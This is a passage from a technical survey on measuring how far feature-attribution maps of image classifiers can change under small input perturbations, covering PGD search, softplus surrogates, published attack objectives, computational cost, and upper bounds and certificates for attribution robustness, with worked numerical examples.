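| | after step 1 | (0.07, −0.08) | (0.470, −0.082) | 0.140 |
| | after step 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.688, −0.088) | 0.197 |

At (0.02, 0.01), both derivatives are positive, so the first step adds 0.05 to each entry. The second step leads to (0.12, 0.11), which lies outside the square, so the projection moves it to the corner (0.1, 0.1). The change there is 0.251, or 0.100 times the length of the original attribution. Further steps also leave the square, and the projection brings them back to the same corner.

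When the search starts from (0.02, −0.03), the derivative with respect to $\delta_2$ is negative, and the search ends in the corner (0.1, −0.1) with a change of 0.197, or 0.079 in relative terms. It cannot get from there to the better corner because, with $\delta_1$ at 0.1, raising $\delta_2$ from −0.1 lowers the objective until $\delta_2$ reaches about −0.058.

This objective is convex, so its maximum over the square lies at a corner, and comparing the four corners confirms that 0.251 is the true max-sensitivity. The opposite corner (−0.1, −0.1) gives the same value. About 32 per cent of the points in the square lead to one of the two corners with lower values. A single search with a random start therefore misses the maximum about one time in three, and three independent searches all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. In a deep network, nobody knows how many local peaks there are or how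 many starting points lead to each, so researchers have to choose the number of restarts based on judgement and available compute.

### Why ReLU networks need a surrogate

For the plain gradient, $J$ is the Hessian, so the search for the worst perturbation depends on the model's second derivatives. In the example, these are constant and nonzero. Inside each linear region of a ReLU network, they are all zero, and so is $\nabla D$. The sign of zero is zero, so the point never moves. The program then returns its random starting points without raising an error, and the score it reports as the worst case is only an estimate from random samples.

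The fault is harder to see for Integrated Gradients, because multiplying by $x_i - b_i$ leaves a nonzero derivative. Take the single unit $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ from the DeepLIFT paper, with a baseline of 0. Above 10, the exact score is $x - 10$, which has slope 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and at $x = 10.1$ only the last of 100 path points lies above the kink. Automatic differentiation of that sum gives a slope of 0.01, a hundredth of the true one, because it misses that a larger $x$ moves more of the path past the kink. With many features, such errors can give some derivatives the wrong sign.

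The usual remedy is to run the search on a copy of the network in which a smooth function, the softplus, replaces every ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Ghorbani and colleagues already did this, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) calls it a common technique for ReLU networks. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) uses it during training, where PGD finds a damaging perturbation for each image and the network then learns from that perturbation.

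The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the rounded corner is. The softplus differs from the ReLU most at $z = 0$, by $\log 2 / \beta$, which is 0.069 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. A larger $\beta$ brings the softplus closer to the ReLU but confines its curvature to a narrower strip around the kink. At a distance of 0.5 from the kink, the second derivative is 0.066 for $\beta = 10$ and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ for $\beta = 100$.

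Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, deal with this by raising $\beta$ geometrically from 10 to 100 during the search, so it is about 32 halfway through. They report slightly better results than with a constant $\beta$ but do not consider the schedule essential. For one network, a DenseNet, they had to raise $\beta$ from 30 to 300 instead, because with a smaller $\beta$ the softplus copy's map no longer resembled the ReLU network's map.

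Whatever the surrogate, the final score has to come from the original network. Take the single unit again, now with the plain gradient, at $x = 9.9$ and with a radius of 0.2. The gradient is 0 below 10 and 1 above it, so the max-sensitivity is 1. Starting at 9.95, a search on the ReLU itself does not move. On a softplus copy with $\beta = 10$, the gradient is 0.27 at 9.9 and 0.38 at 9.95, and it keeps rising, so the search climbs to the edge of the ball at 10.1. The copy's gradient there is 0.73, a change of only 0.46. In the original network the same perturbation changes the attribution from 0 to 1. Scoring it on the copy would report less than half the real sensitivity. (A search that starts below 9.9 goes the other way and ends at 9.7, where the original attribution has not changed, so restarts matter here too.)

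This rule also means that a poor surrogate cannot inflate the score, because any point in the ball is a legitimate perturbation of the original input, however the search found it. If the surrogate is misleading, the search will just find a less damaging point.

There are ways to avoid replacing the activations. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) smooths only the ReLU's derivative during back-propagation, using a function that follows it closely and has a non-zero slope everywhere. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability of a class instead of its logit. If $W$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits in the current linear region and $p$ the vector of class probabilities, the negative log-probability has the Hessian

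$$W^\top \big( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top \big) W,$$

which is generally not zero. They argue that this removes the need for a softplus copy and brings the test closer to the network as people actually use it. All of this curvature comes from the softmax, though. The derivatives carry no information about what happens to $W$ beyond the border of the region, and in a ReLU network the jumps at those borders can account for much of the sensitivity. The search can still cross a border, but it has no slope leading it towards the jump.

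### What the published attacks maximise

The literature contains several objectives besides the squared distance, and they can lead to quite different perturbations. Ghorbani and colleagues define three, all on maps whose scores are non-negative and sum to 1. The top-$k$ attack takes score away from the original top features. The mass-centre attack moves the centre of the map,

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} \Phi_{ij}(x)\,(i, j),$$

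where $\Phi_{ij}$ is the normalised score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Their targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has picked beforehand. In their example, the classifier correctly recognises a trailer truck, and with a radius of 8 the attack shifts the emphasis of the map to a cloud above it.

A row of four pixels with the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose centre of mass is at position 1.6, shows how the first two of these differ. For a top-1 attack, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) would be equally good results, because both lower the first pixel's score by the same amount. The centre moves by 0.6 in the first map and by 1.8 in the second, so the second is a better result for the mass-centre attack. On ImageNet photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the two attacks did about equally well as measured by rank correlation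 and overlap of the top 1,000 pixels, but that the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly.

The choice of objective matters even in the two-feature example. The corner (0.1, 0.1) had the largest ℓ2 change, but the attribution there is (2.42, 1.32), exactly 1.1 times the original. A heat map with rescaled colours would look the same, and after normalisation the first feature's share is still 64.7 per cent. A top-1 attack selects the corner (−0.1, 0.1) instead, where the share falls to 61.2 per cent, even though the ℓ2 change is only 0.197. Both results are correct for their objectives, but a sensitivity score is easier to interpret when the search maximises the quantity that the score reports.

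Dombrowski and colleagues set a more ambitious goal. They choose a complete target map $\Phi^{\text{target}}$, such as the explanation of a cat photograph, and alter a photograph of a dog until its explanation matches. Their loss, which they minimise, is

$$\|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second is a penalty on any change in the outputs. Since the original map is normally far from the target, the loss has a slope at the original image and needs no random start.

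After each step, Dombrowski and colleagues clamp the image to valid pixel values, but they do not limit its distance from the original. They check afterwards that the two images are similar. Their result shows that a map can take on almost any appearance, but it does not establish how much the map can change within a given radius. If an image happens to lie within distance $r$ of the original, the change in its map is a lower bound on the maximum for that radius, though the search did not try to make that change large. Adding a projection to each step would enforce a fixed radius, and replacing the target term with minus the squared distance from the original map would turn the method into a search for max-sensitivity.

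The output penalty is also stricter than the prediction constraint, which fixes only the top class. Dombrowski and colleagues penalize changes to the whole output vector, and in their experiments with the VGG-16 network the median change in that vector was on the order of 0.001. A strict penalty rules out the objection that the map changed because the model's confidence had dropped. It also leaves fewer perturbations to choose from, so the largest change they can produce in the map may be smaller. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a similar penalty on the log-probabilities but give it a weight of only 0.0001.

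### The procedure of Myana and colleagues

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use a more recent procedure that combines a fixed ball, a penalty and restarts. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, they propose ERIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, and first measure its stability with random perturbations. No finite sample can cover every direction in such a high-dimensional space, so they add a PGD search at the same ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. That radius would be about 25 grey levels if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, or about 6 if they have also been divided by their standard deviation.

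Their objective is

$$1 - \cos\big(\Phi(x + \delta), \Phi(x)\big) - \lambda \Big[ \max_{c \ne y} f_c(x + \delta) - f_y(x + \delta) + m \Big]_+,$$

where $y$ is the predicted class, $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $[z]_+$ means $\max(z, 0)$. The first part grows with the angle between the two maps and ignores their lengths. The bracket is a margin penalty. With the default settings $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0$, it stays at zero as long as $y$ has the highest logit. If another class overtakes $y$ by 0.3, the objective loses 0.3, slightly more than it would gain from turning the map by 45 degrees. The penalty therefore lets the search roam freely among inputs with the right label and pulls it back when it strays across the boundary.

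Each search takes 100 signed steps. The step size follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its initial value, so the early steps can cross the ball and the late ones can settle near a peak. Myana and colleagues run three searches per image. One starts from a random point in a ball with a hundredth of the full radius, and the other two start anywhere in the full ball. The first search starts close to the original image but not at it, because the cosine term has zero slope there.

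A penalty discourages label changes but cannot rule them out. If a search still ends with a changed label, Myana and colleagues backtrack by shrinking the perturbation until the original label returns. This must eventually succeed because shrinking moves the image back toward the original. The smaller perturbation also stays inside the ball.

Two of their six networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV4, contain ReLUs (MobileNetV4 only in some stages), so they search on a softplus copy of each. The other four use smooth activations (GELU or SiLU) and need no copy. All scores come from the original networks, and each image's score is the largest of its three endpoints' scores. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, the median attribution change was 2.04 with this procedure, compared with 0.69 with random sampling.

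The procedure searches for the largest angle but reports the ℓ2 change in the map, along with two ratios based on that change, so it can miss the largest change. In the two-feature example, the angle is zero at the corner (0.1, 0.1), so the search would avoid that corner and settle at (0.1, −0.1) or (−0.1, 0.1). The reported change would be 0.197, 21 per cent below the true maximum of 0.251. Myana and colleagues also keep only the endpoint of each search, while Ghorbani and colleagues keep the best point along the way. A direct estimate of max-sensitivity would replace the cosine term with the squared ℓ2 distance and score every point with the right label.

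### The cost in model passes

The formula for $\nabla D$ needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without building the whole matrix. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries. According to Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024), in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, the product in standard theory takes the same order of magnitude of computation as a gradient. A post in a PyTorch forum thread, *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, estimates that the usual method of differentiating twice takes one forward pass, the equivalent of one more for the first backward pass, and two for the second. By that estimate, each step on a plain gradient map takes about as much computation as 4 forward passes, compared with 2 for computing the map once.

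Integrated Gradients multiplies this by the number of points on its path. The following estimates use the published settings and leave out the final scoring:

| Search | Steps | Restarts | Path points | Forward-pass equivalents per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, plain gradient | 300 | 1 | – | 1,200 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | 300 | 1 | 100 | 120,000 |
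| Dombrowski and colleagues, plain gradient | 1,500 | 1 | – | 6,000 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | 500 | 1 | 30 | 60,000 |
| Myana and colleagues, Integrated Gradients | 100 | 3 | 200 | 240,000 |

The last row assumes that the search uses all 200 path points, as the final scoring does. Using fewer points during the search reduces the computation proportionally. The random test of Myana and colleagues draws 50 perturbations per image and needs one forward and one backward pass for each path point, or about 20,000 forward-pass equivalents. The PGD search therefore takes up to 12 times as much computation as the random test.

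They also timed Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, at about 1.6 milliseconds per path point on an A100 graphics processor. Doubling this to account for the second derivatives gives a search time of a little over three minutes per image, or more than five hours for 100 images. This is fast enough for testing an explainer but too slow to run alongside every explanation a user requests. Plain gradients take hundreds of times less computation, so there is little reason to stop at three restarts.

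### Explainers that the search cannot differentiate

PGD also requires that the attribution change smoothly enough with the input for its derivatives to be useful. Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) does not meet this requirement. It builds its path from the baseline to the input step by step, avoiding regions where the gradient is large. To do so, it selects features by a quantile of their gradients, applies a rule for saturation and repeats an inner loop until a condition holds. A tiny change in the input can alter any of these choices and make the attribution jump. Myana and colleagues consider gradient-based worst-case search ill-posed for Guided IG and leave this explainer out of their attack.

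Guided IG's absence from the results is not evidence that it is stable. An explainer whose attributions jump may well be very sensitive, and a search that cannot follow their slope would underestimate that sensitivity. Random sampling still works because it needs only the attributions themselves, but comparing a sampled score for Guided IG with a PGD score for another explainer would favour Guided IG.

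Myana and colleagues also exclude Blur IG, whose path consists of increasingly blurred copies of the image, but only because of the computation time. Each path point takes about six times as long as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, and differentiating through the blur adds more time. Their attack also omits SmoothGrad, but randomness alone doesn't prevent the use of PGD. Once the noise samples are fixed, the average is a deterministic function of the input, and Dombrowski and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad maps directly, with 1,500 iterations per image.

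Occlusion avoids the second-derivative problem. Its scores are differences between outputs, so $J$ contains only first derivatives of the model, which exist almost everywhere for a ReLU network. LIME and SHAP also use only the model's outputs, but researchers have used other kinds of search for them because these methods involve random masks and fitted models.

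## How close the search comes to the true maximum

If a search finds a perturbation in the ball that changes the attribution by 2, the max-sensitivity is at least 2. It may be higher, because the search may have missed a more damaging perturbation. Projected gradient descent and random sampling therefore both give lower bounds on the maximum, and the larger of any two results is always the better estimate. An upper bound, which the change cannot exceed anywhere in the ball, requires a proof because a search cannot check infinitely many points.

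The difference matters when people compare explainers. Suppose the search finds a worst change of 0.3 for explainer A and 0.5 for explainer B. The true maximum for B is at least 0.5, but the true maximum for A could be 0.9 at a point the search missed. To prove that A is more stable, one needs an upper bound for A below 0.5.

### Why random samples miss the worst case

Take an explainer that responds to the input in only one direction, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the attribution by $|\sum_i v_i \delta_i|$ for some fixed vector $v$. If each $\delta_i$ is $r$ or $-r$ at random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of $r\|v\|_2$. The worst perturbation gives each $\delta_i$ the sign of $v_i$, so that all the terms add up:

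$$\text{random signs: about } r\|v\|_2, \qquad \text{worst case: } r\|v\|_1.$$

The ratio between the two is 1 if $v$ has a single nonzero entry and $\sqrt{d}$ if all its entries are equally large. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388.

Drawing more samples helps very little. The best of 50 draws typically reaches about 2.5 standard deviations, and the best of 600 about 3.3. If the entries of $v$ all have the same magnitude, the chance that one draw reaches even a tenth of the worst case is below 1 in $10^{326}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. PGD gets all the signs right in its first step because the gradient of its objective is a multiple of $v$.

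The gap can also be small. Suppose each score depends only on its own feature, with slope $c_i$. The attribution then changes by $\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2 \delta_i^2}$, so the signs of the $\delta_i$ do not matter and every corner of the ℓ∞ ball gives the maximum. Points drawn uniformly from the ball reach about 58 per cent of the maximum ($1/\sqrt{3}$), because most features move by less than $r$. Drawing random corners instead would close this gap without more samples. Real explainers fall somewhere between these two cases, and the number of samples alone is not enough to determine how far a sampled estimate falls below the maximum.

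Common protocols use few samples. Captum draws 10 points by default, and Martino and Tschiatschek also use 10. They report that their explainer has a lower median score than Integrated Gradients on two of six networks and a higher one on the other four. Each score is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a stronger search could change which explainer has the lower median.

### PGD against 50 random samples

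Myana and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet photographs with the same ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, so their results show how much a search adds. The table gives their scores for Integrated Gradients. The absolute score is the ℓ2 change in the attribution. The relative score is the relative change in the attribution divided by the relative change in the input. Myana and colleagues call this relative input stability, but they calculate each relative change by dividing one norm by another, whereas Agarwal and colleagues divide feature by feature.

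| Network | Absolute, 50 samples | Absolute, PGD | PGD / samples | Relative, 50 samples | Relative, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 2.040 | 3.0 | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 1.270 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 1.765 | 2.0 | 23.1 | 40.6 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 1.293 | 2.8 | 20.6 | 52.3 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 1.166 | 1.8 | 134.2 | 65.5 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 1.393 | 2.2 | 42.1 | 77.7 |

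PGD finds 1.8 to 3.7 times the change that 50 samples find. The factor differs between explainers, so multiplying sampled scores by a single constant would not correct them. For IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration), a relative of Integrated Gradients, the factor ranges from 1.8 to 6.4. For ERIG, the explainer that Myana and colleagues propose, it ranges from 1.1 on ViT-Base to 13 on EfficientNet.

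The three explainers rank in the same order by absolute score under PGD as under sampling. ERIG has the lowest scores on every network, and its PGD scores are below the sampled scores of every other explainer in the study. This is good evidence, but not proof, that ERIG's maps change less. Its PGD scores are also lower bounds, and the 13-fold increase on EfficientNet shows how much a lower bound can rise when the search improves.

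### Where PGD scored lower than sampling

On EVA-02, the relative score of Integrated Gradients is 134.2 with random samples but 65.5 with PGD. ERIG's relative score is also lower with PGD than with random samples on ResNet101 (1.03 versus 1.07) and ViT-Base (4.4 versus 4.9), and its Lipschitz estimate on ViT-Base is slightly lower too. If a random sample gives a higher value than PGD, then PGD missed a more damaging perturbation, unless the sample violates a constraint on the search.

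Several features of the procedure could cause this. The search tries to increase the angle between the two maps and keeps only its endpoints, so it can miss larger changes along the way. It must also preserve the predicted label. The formulas for the random test do not include this condition, so the random test can count points that PGD has to reject. Finally, the relative score divides by the size of the perturbation, which the search ignores. A small perturbation can have the highest ratio, but signed steps push features towards the edge of the ball.

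The last effect is too small to explain the result on EVA-02. Dividing the absolute score by the Lipschitz estimate gives a typical perturbation length of about 45 for the random test and 49 for PGD, a difference of 10 per cent.

The formulas also suggest that PGD missed the maximum on some EVA-02 images. For any one image, the relative score equals the Lipschitz estimate multiplied by $\|x\|/\|\Phi(x)\|$, which does not depend on the perturbation. Yet on EVA-02 the Lipschitz estimate rose from 0.0146 to 0.0237 under PGD while the relative score halved. If both results summarise the same images in the same way, PGD must have done worse than sampling on some of them, probably those with weak attributions, for which the multiplier is large.

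A simple remedy is to score the random points and every point that PGD visits, discard those that change the label, and report the largest value for each image. This value can't be lower than the one either method finds alone under the same label rule, and finding it takes little more computation than running both.

### How normalisation changes the ranking

The ranking of explainers by PGD score can also depend strongly on the scale of the attributions. On EfficientNet, IDGI appears 50 times more stable than Integrated Gradients by absolute score (0.0254 against 1.27), but slightly less stable by relative score (77.8 against 65.0). The ranking also reverses on ViT-Base (58.3 against 52.3 in relative terms), and the two explainers are practically tied on EVA-02.

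Almost all of IDGI's absolute advantage comes from smaller scores. The published figures imply that its maps on EfficientNet, treated as vectors, are about 1/50 as long as those of Integrated Gradients. At each step along the path, IDGI divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so the map cannot be longer than the total movement of the output along the path. Integrated Gradients can give some features large positive scores and others large negative scores, which cancel in the sum but still add to the map's length.

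ERIG still leads after normalisation, but by a smaller margin. On ResNet101, its absolute score is about 257 times lower than that of the next-best explainer, and its relative score is 63 times lower. On MobileNetV4, the factors are 10 and 3.6.

### Upper bounds from a linear approximation

Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), try to bound the maximum from above. They assume that the explainer is linear within the ball, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the attribution by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores at $x$. The largest singular value of $J$, written $\xi$, is the most that $J$ can stretch any vector. For an ℓ2 ball this gives

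$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\|_2 \le \xi r.$$

In the two-feature example of the previous section, $J$ has rows (2, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and $\xi$ is 2.04. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.204, which is the exact maximum because the function's gradient is linear.

The ℓ∞ ball is harder. Finding the exact maximum there is NP-hard in general, even when the explainer is linear. One way out is to multiply the ℓ2 bound by $\sqrt{d}$, because the ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius $r\sqrt{d}$. In the example this gives 0.288, compared with a true maximum of 0.251, but for a large image the factor of 388 makes the bound useless. Wang and Kong therefore write the squared change as a sum over pairs of features and replace every term by the largest value it could take. With $P = J^\top J$,

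$$\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j \;\le\; r^2 \sum_{i,j} |P_{ij}|.$$

In the example, the absolute entries of $P$ sum to 6.28, so the bound is $0.1\sqrt{6.28} = 0.251$, which again equals the exact maximum. With more features, the bound usually exceeds the maximum because no single choice of signs makes all the terms positive. The bound also holds under the prediction constraint, because adding a constraint cannot raise the maximum.

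Wang and Kong compared the ℓ∞ bound with a 200-step version of the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, using Integrated Gradients on six networks trained for robustness. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.1, the attack changed the explanation by 0.20 to 0.41 on average, depending on the network, and the average bound was 1.9 to 2.4 times as high. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the bound was up to 4.8 times as high. If the bounds hold, the CIFAR-10 attacks reached at least 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum on average. The true share is probably higher, because Wang and Kong averaged 20 attacks per image instead of taking the most damaging one, and because the attack was not designed to maximise the distance.

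They also report that for Integrated Gradients the diagonal dominates the derivative matrix, which means each score depends mainly on its own feature. If this also holds for ImageNet networks, it would help explain why PGD beat random sampling by a factor of 2 to 4 rather than hundreds.

### Whether the linear bound is a guarantee

The linearity assumption does not always hold. In the ℓ2 tests with the prediction constraint, up to 6.2 per cent of the attacked attributions lay outside the bound, although the share was below 0.5 per cent for every CIFAR-10 network. This may also have been a weak test of the bound. For ℓ2, Wang and Kong used a 20-step PGD attack that they credit to Mądry and colleagues and list separately from the attribution attack. If that attack maximizes the classification loss, as the original does, it does not search for large changes in the attribution.

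The linear bound can be too low, as it is for the function $f(x) = x^3$ from the section on definitions. At $x = 1$ the gradient has a slope of 6, so for a radius of 0.1 the bound is 0.6, but the true max-sensitivity is 0.63.

To repair such cases, Wang and Kong multiply the bound by a factor that estimates the error of the linear approximation (the Taylor remainder):

$$c = \max\left(1, \; \frac{\|\Phi(x + r v) - \Phi(x)\|_2}{\xi r}\right).$$

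The corrected bound $c\,\xi r$ is the larger of the linear estimate and the actual change at $x + rv$, where $v$ is the unit direction that $J$ stretches most. The linear estimate can be too low, and the change at one point is only a lower bound on the maximum change over the ball, so the corrected bound is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere in the ball.

The function in the cubic example has only one feature, so $v$ can be $+1$ or $-1$, and the computation may return either. With $+1$, the test point is 1.1, the measured change is 0.63 and the corrected bound is right. With $-1$, the test point is 0.9, the measured change is 0.57 and the bound stays at 0.6, which is too low.

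A guarantee requires a limit $K$ on how much $J$ changes per unit of distance anywhere in the ball. The linear approximation is then off by at most $K r^2 / 2$, and adding this to $\xi r$ gives an ℓ2 bound. For the cubic function, $K$ is 6, so the bound is 0.6 + 0.03 = 0.63. For the plain gradient, $K$ is a limit on the model's third derivatives. Such limits are hard to obtain for deep networks. Myana and colleagues note that even the Lipschitz constants of a deep network and its gradient are generally intractable.

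For ReLU networks, Wang and Kong compute $J$ on a softplus copy. If the copy approximates the original network poorly, an upper bound computed from it can be too low, although a lower bound remains valid. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit at $x = 9.9$, with a radius of 0.2 and $\beta = 10$, the linear bound on the plain gradient is 0.39, but the original unit's gradient changes by 1.

More than 10 million attacks in the experiments support the bounds, and none of the ℓ∞ attacks exceeded them. The bounds are therefore useful estimates of the maximum. But the true maximum could still be higher, because the attacks may have missed it.

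### Interval bounds that cover the whole ball

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) bound the gradient without using the linear approximation. They represent an ℓ∞ ball as an interval for each feature and pass these intervals through the network, computing a lower and an upper limit for every unit at each layer. They then do the same for the backward pass that computes the gradient. This gives an interval for each entry of the gradient, and together these intervals form a box that contains every gradient an attacker could produce within the ball. The distance from the original gradient to the farthest corner of the box is an upper bound on the plain gradient's max-sensitivity. The method requires affine layers, such as convolutions, and activation functions that never decrease. It takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

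The bound can be far too high, because interval arithmetic forgets that different units depend on the same input. Consider a network with two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x),$$

which is just a complicated way of writing $x - 10$. Its gradient is 1 on both sides of the kink. At $x = 9.9$ with a radius of 0.2, either unit can be on or off, so each contributes a slope between 0 and 1. Exactly one of them is on at any point other than the kink, but the intervals do not record this. They give a gradient between 0 and 2 and therefore a bound of 1 on a change that is really 0.

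Such errors build up over many layers. To limit them, Wicker and colleagues include the bound in training, so that the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Of the training methods they compared, only this one produced networks with certified explanations on all six datasets, which range from financial tables to medical images. The method is therefore most useful for networks trained with certification in mind. For a network trained in the ordinary way, a very high bound may be due more to wide intervals than to the explainer's sensitivity.

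### Certificates for smoothed attributions

Another approach changes the explainer so that a proof becomes easier. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over all points in an ℓ2 ball of radius $s$ around the input. Call the result $h(x)$. If the input moves a little, the new averaging ball overlaps the old one, and the shared part contributes equally to both averages. Only the parts that belong to one ball and not the other can make a difference, so

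$$\|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 \;\le\; a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where no attribution is longer than $M$, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume of the parts that do not overlap. This step is sound and needs neither second derivatives nor a softplus copy. If the balls do not overlap at all, the ratio is 2 and the bound becomes $2M$, the trivial limit for any explainer whose attributions have bounded length.

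Wang and Kong then convert this into a lower bound on the cosine between the two smoothed maps:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2 + a^2}}.$$

This conversion contains an error. The formula gives the cosine when the change is perpendicular to $h(x)$, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. Suppose $h(x) = (1, 0)$ and $a = 0.6$. A perpendicular change leads to (1, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.86. A change of the same length can also lead to (0.64, 0.48), with a cosine of 0.80. The correct bound is

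$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x')\big) \ge \sqrt{1 - a^2 / \|h(x)\|_2^2} \qquad \text{if } a < \|h(x)\|_2.$$

If $a$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|_2$, the bound on the change allows the map to point in any direction. This happens whenever $T$ is below 0.707.

All the values of $T$ that Wang and Kong report for fixed radii are below that threshold. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they range from 0.30 to 0.64 at a perturbation radius of 0.5. For ImageNet, they range from 0.17 to 0.30 at radii from 0.5 to 2. The corrected formula therefore guarantees nothing about the direction of the map in any of these cases. The highest MNIST values, between 0.51 and 0.64 at a smoothing radius of 3.5, should be impossible. An average of attributions can't be longer than $M$, which limits $T$ to about 0.46 at that radius. The $M$ used in the experiments was probably too small to be a true limit.

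A correct guarantee needs much stronger smoothing. Even in the best case, the non-overlapping volume has to be smaller than the volume of one ball, which in high dimensions requires the smoothing radius $s$ to exceed about $0.74\, r \sqrt{d}$, where $r$ is the length of the perturbation. For a 224 × 224 image and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5, the radius must exceed about 144. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the average at that radius includes images whose values typically differ from the original by about 94 grey levels. Wang and Kong say a radius of 75 is enough to keep the cosine above 0.9. They attacked 200,000 images per setting on MNIST without finding a violation of their bound, but such a test rarely exposes a faulty proof when the claimed minimum is as low as 0.3.

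Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify something more modest and obtain a firmer result. They mark each pixel as belonging to the top $K$ per cent of scores or not, and repeat this for many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, they certify that mark for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

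$$R = \sigma\, q(\tau),$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $\tau$. Within this radius, the pixel keeps its mark in most noisy copies of the perturbed image. Pixels that do not reach the threshold get no certificate. The proof treats the explainer as a black box, so it also covers occlusion and RISE. Since the shares come from a finite number of copies, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

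Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 5 ImageNet networks and found that layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE best balanced certified robustness, localisation and faithfulness. Their certificates identify which pixels stay among the most important, whereas a bound on the whole map gives a single number that a few unstable pixels can dominate. The certificates do not limit how far the scores move, and they apply to the smoothed map of pixels marked as important, not to the original attribution.

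*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation selects. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a softer version because earlier certificates were often too conservative. Neither kind of guarantee limits how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

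The certificates of Anani and colleagues also cover much smaller perturbations than the PGD tests do. For example, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.32. The ℓ∞ ball that Myana and colleagues search contains perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 38.8 on a 224 × 224 image, about 120 times as long. None of these methods gives a useful upper bound for a ball of that size on an ordinary ImageNet network, so how far the PGD score of 2.04 on ResNet101 is from the true maximum remains unknown.

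## Gradient-based explainers: why they move and how far

A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so no perturbation can change its plain gradient map. When the map of a deep network moves, the cause is curvature in the model. For a small perturbation $\delta$, Ghorbani and colleagues estimate the change as

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at $x$. An attack on the map therefore looks for a small $\delta$ that $H$ stretches a great deal.

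### One unit with many inputs

The simplest curved model passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a non-linear function, $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top$. A perturbation thus changes the score of feature $i$ by about $g''(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot \delta)\,w_i$. Dividing by the original score gives

$$\frac{\Delta \Phi_i}{\Phi_i} \approx (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

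In an ℓ∞ ball of radius $r$, $w \cdot \delta$ is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $r$ times the sign of $w_i$. It then equals $r\|w\|_1$, so the relative change grows with the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

To put numbers to this, suppose that $w$ has an ℓ2 length of 1 and that its entries are all equally large, some positive and some negative. Its ℓ1 norm is then $\sqrt{d}$. Let $g$ be the logistic function and let $w \cdot x = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a ratio $g''/g'$ of −0.76. Now shift every pixel value by half a grey level, which is 0.00196 on a scale from 0 to 1:

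| Colour image | Inputs | $\lVert w \rVert_1$ | Estimated relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 8% |
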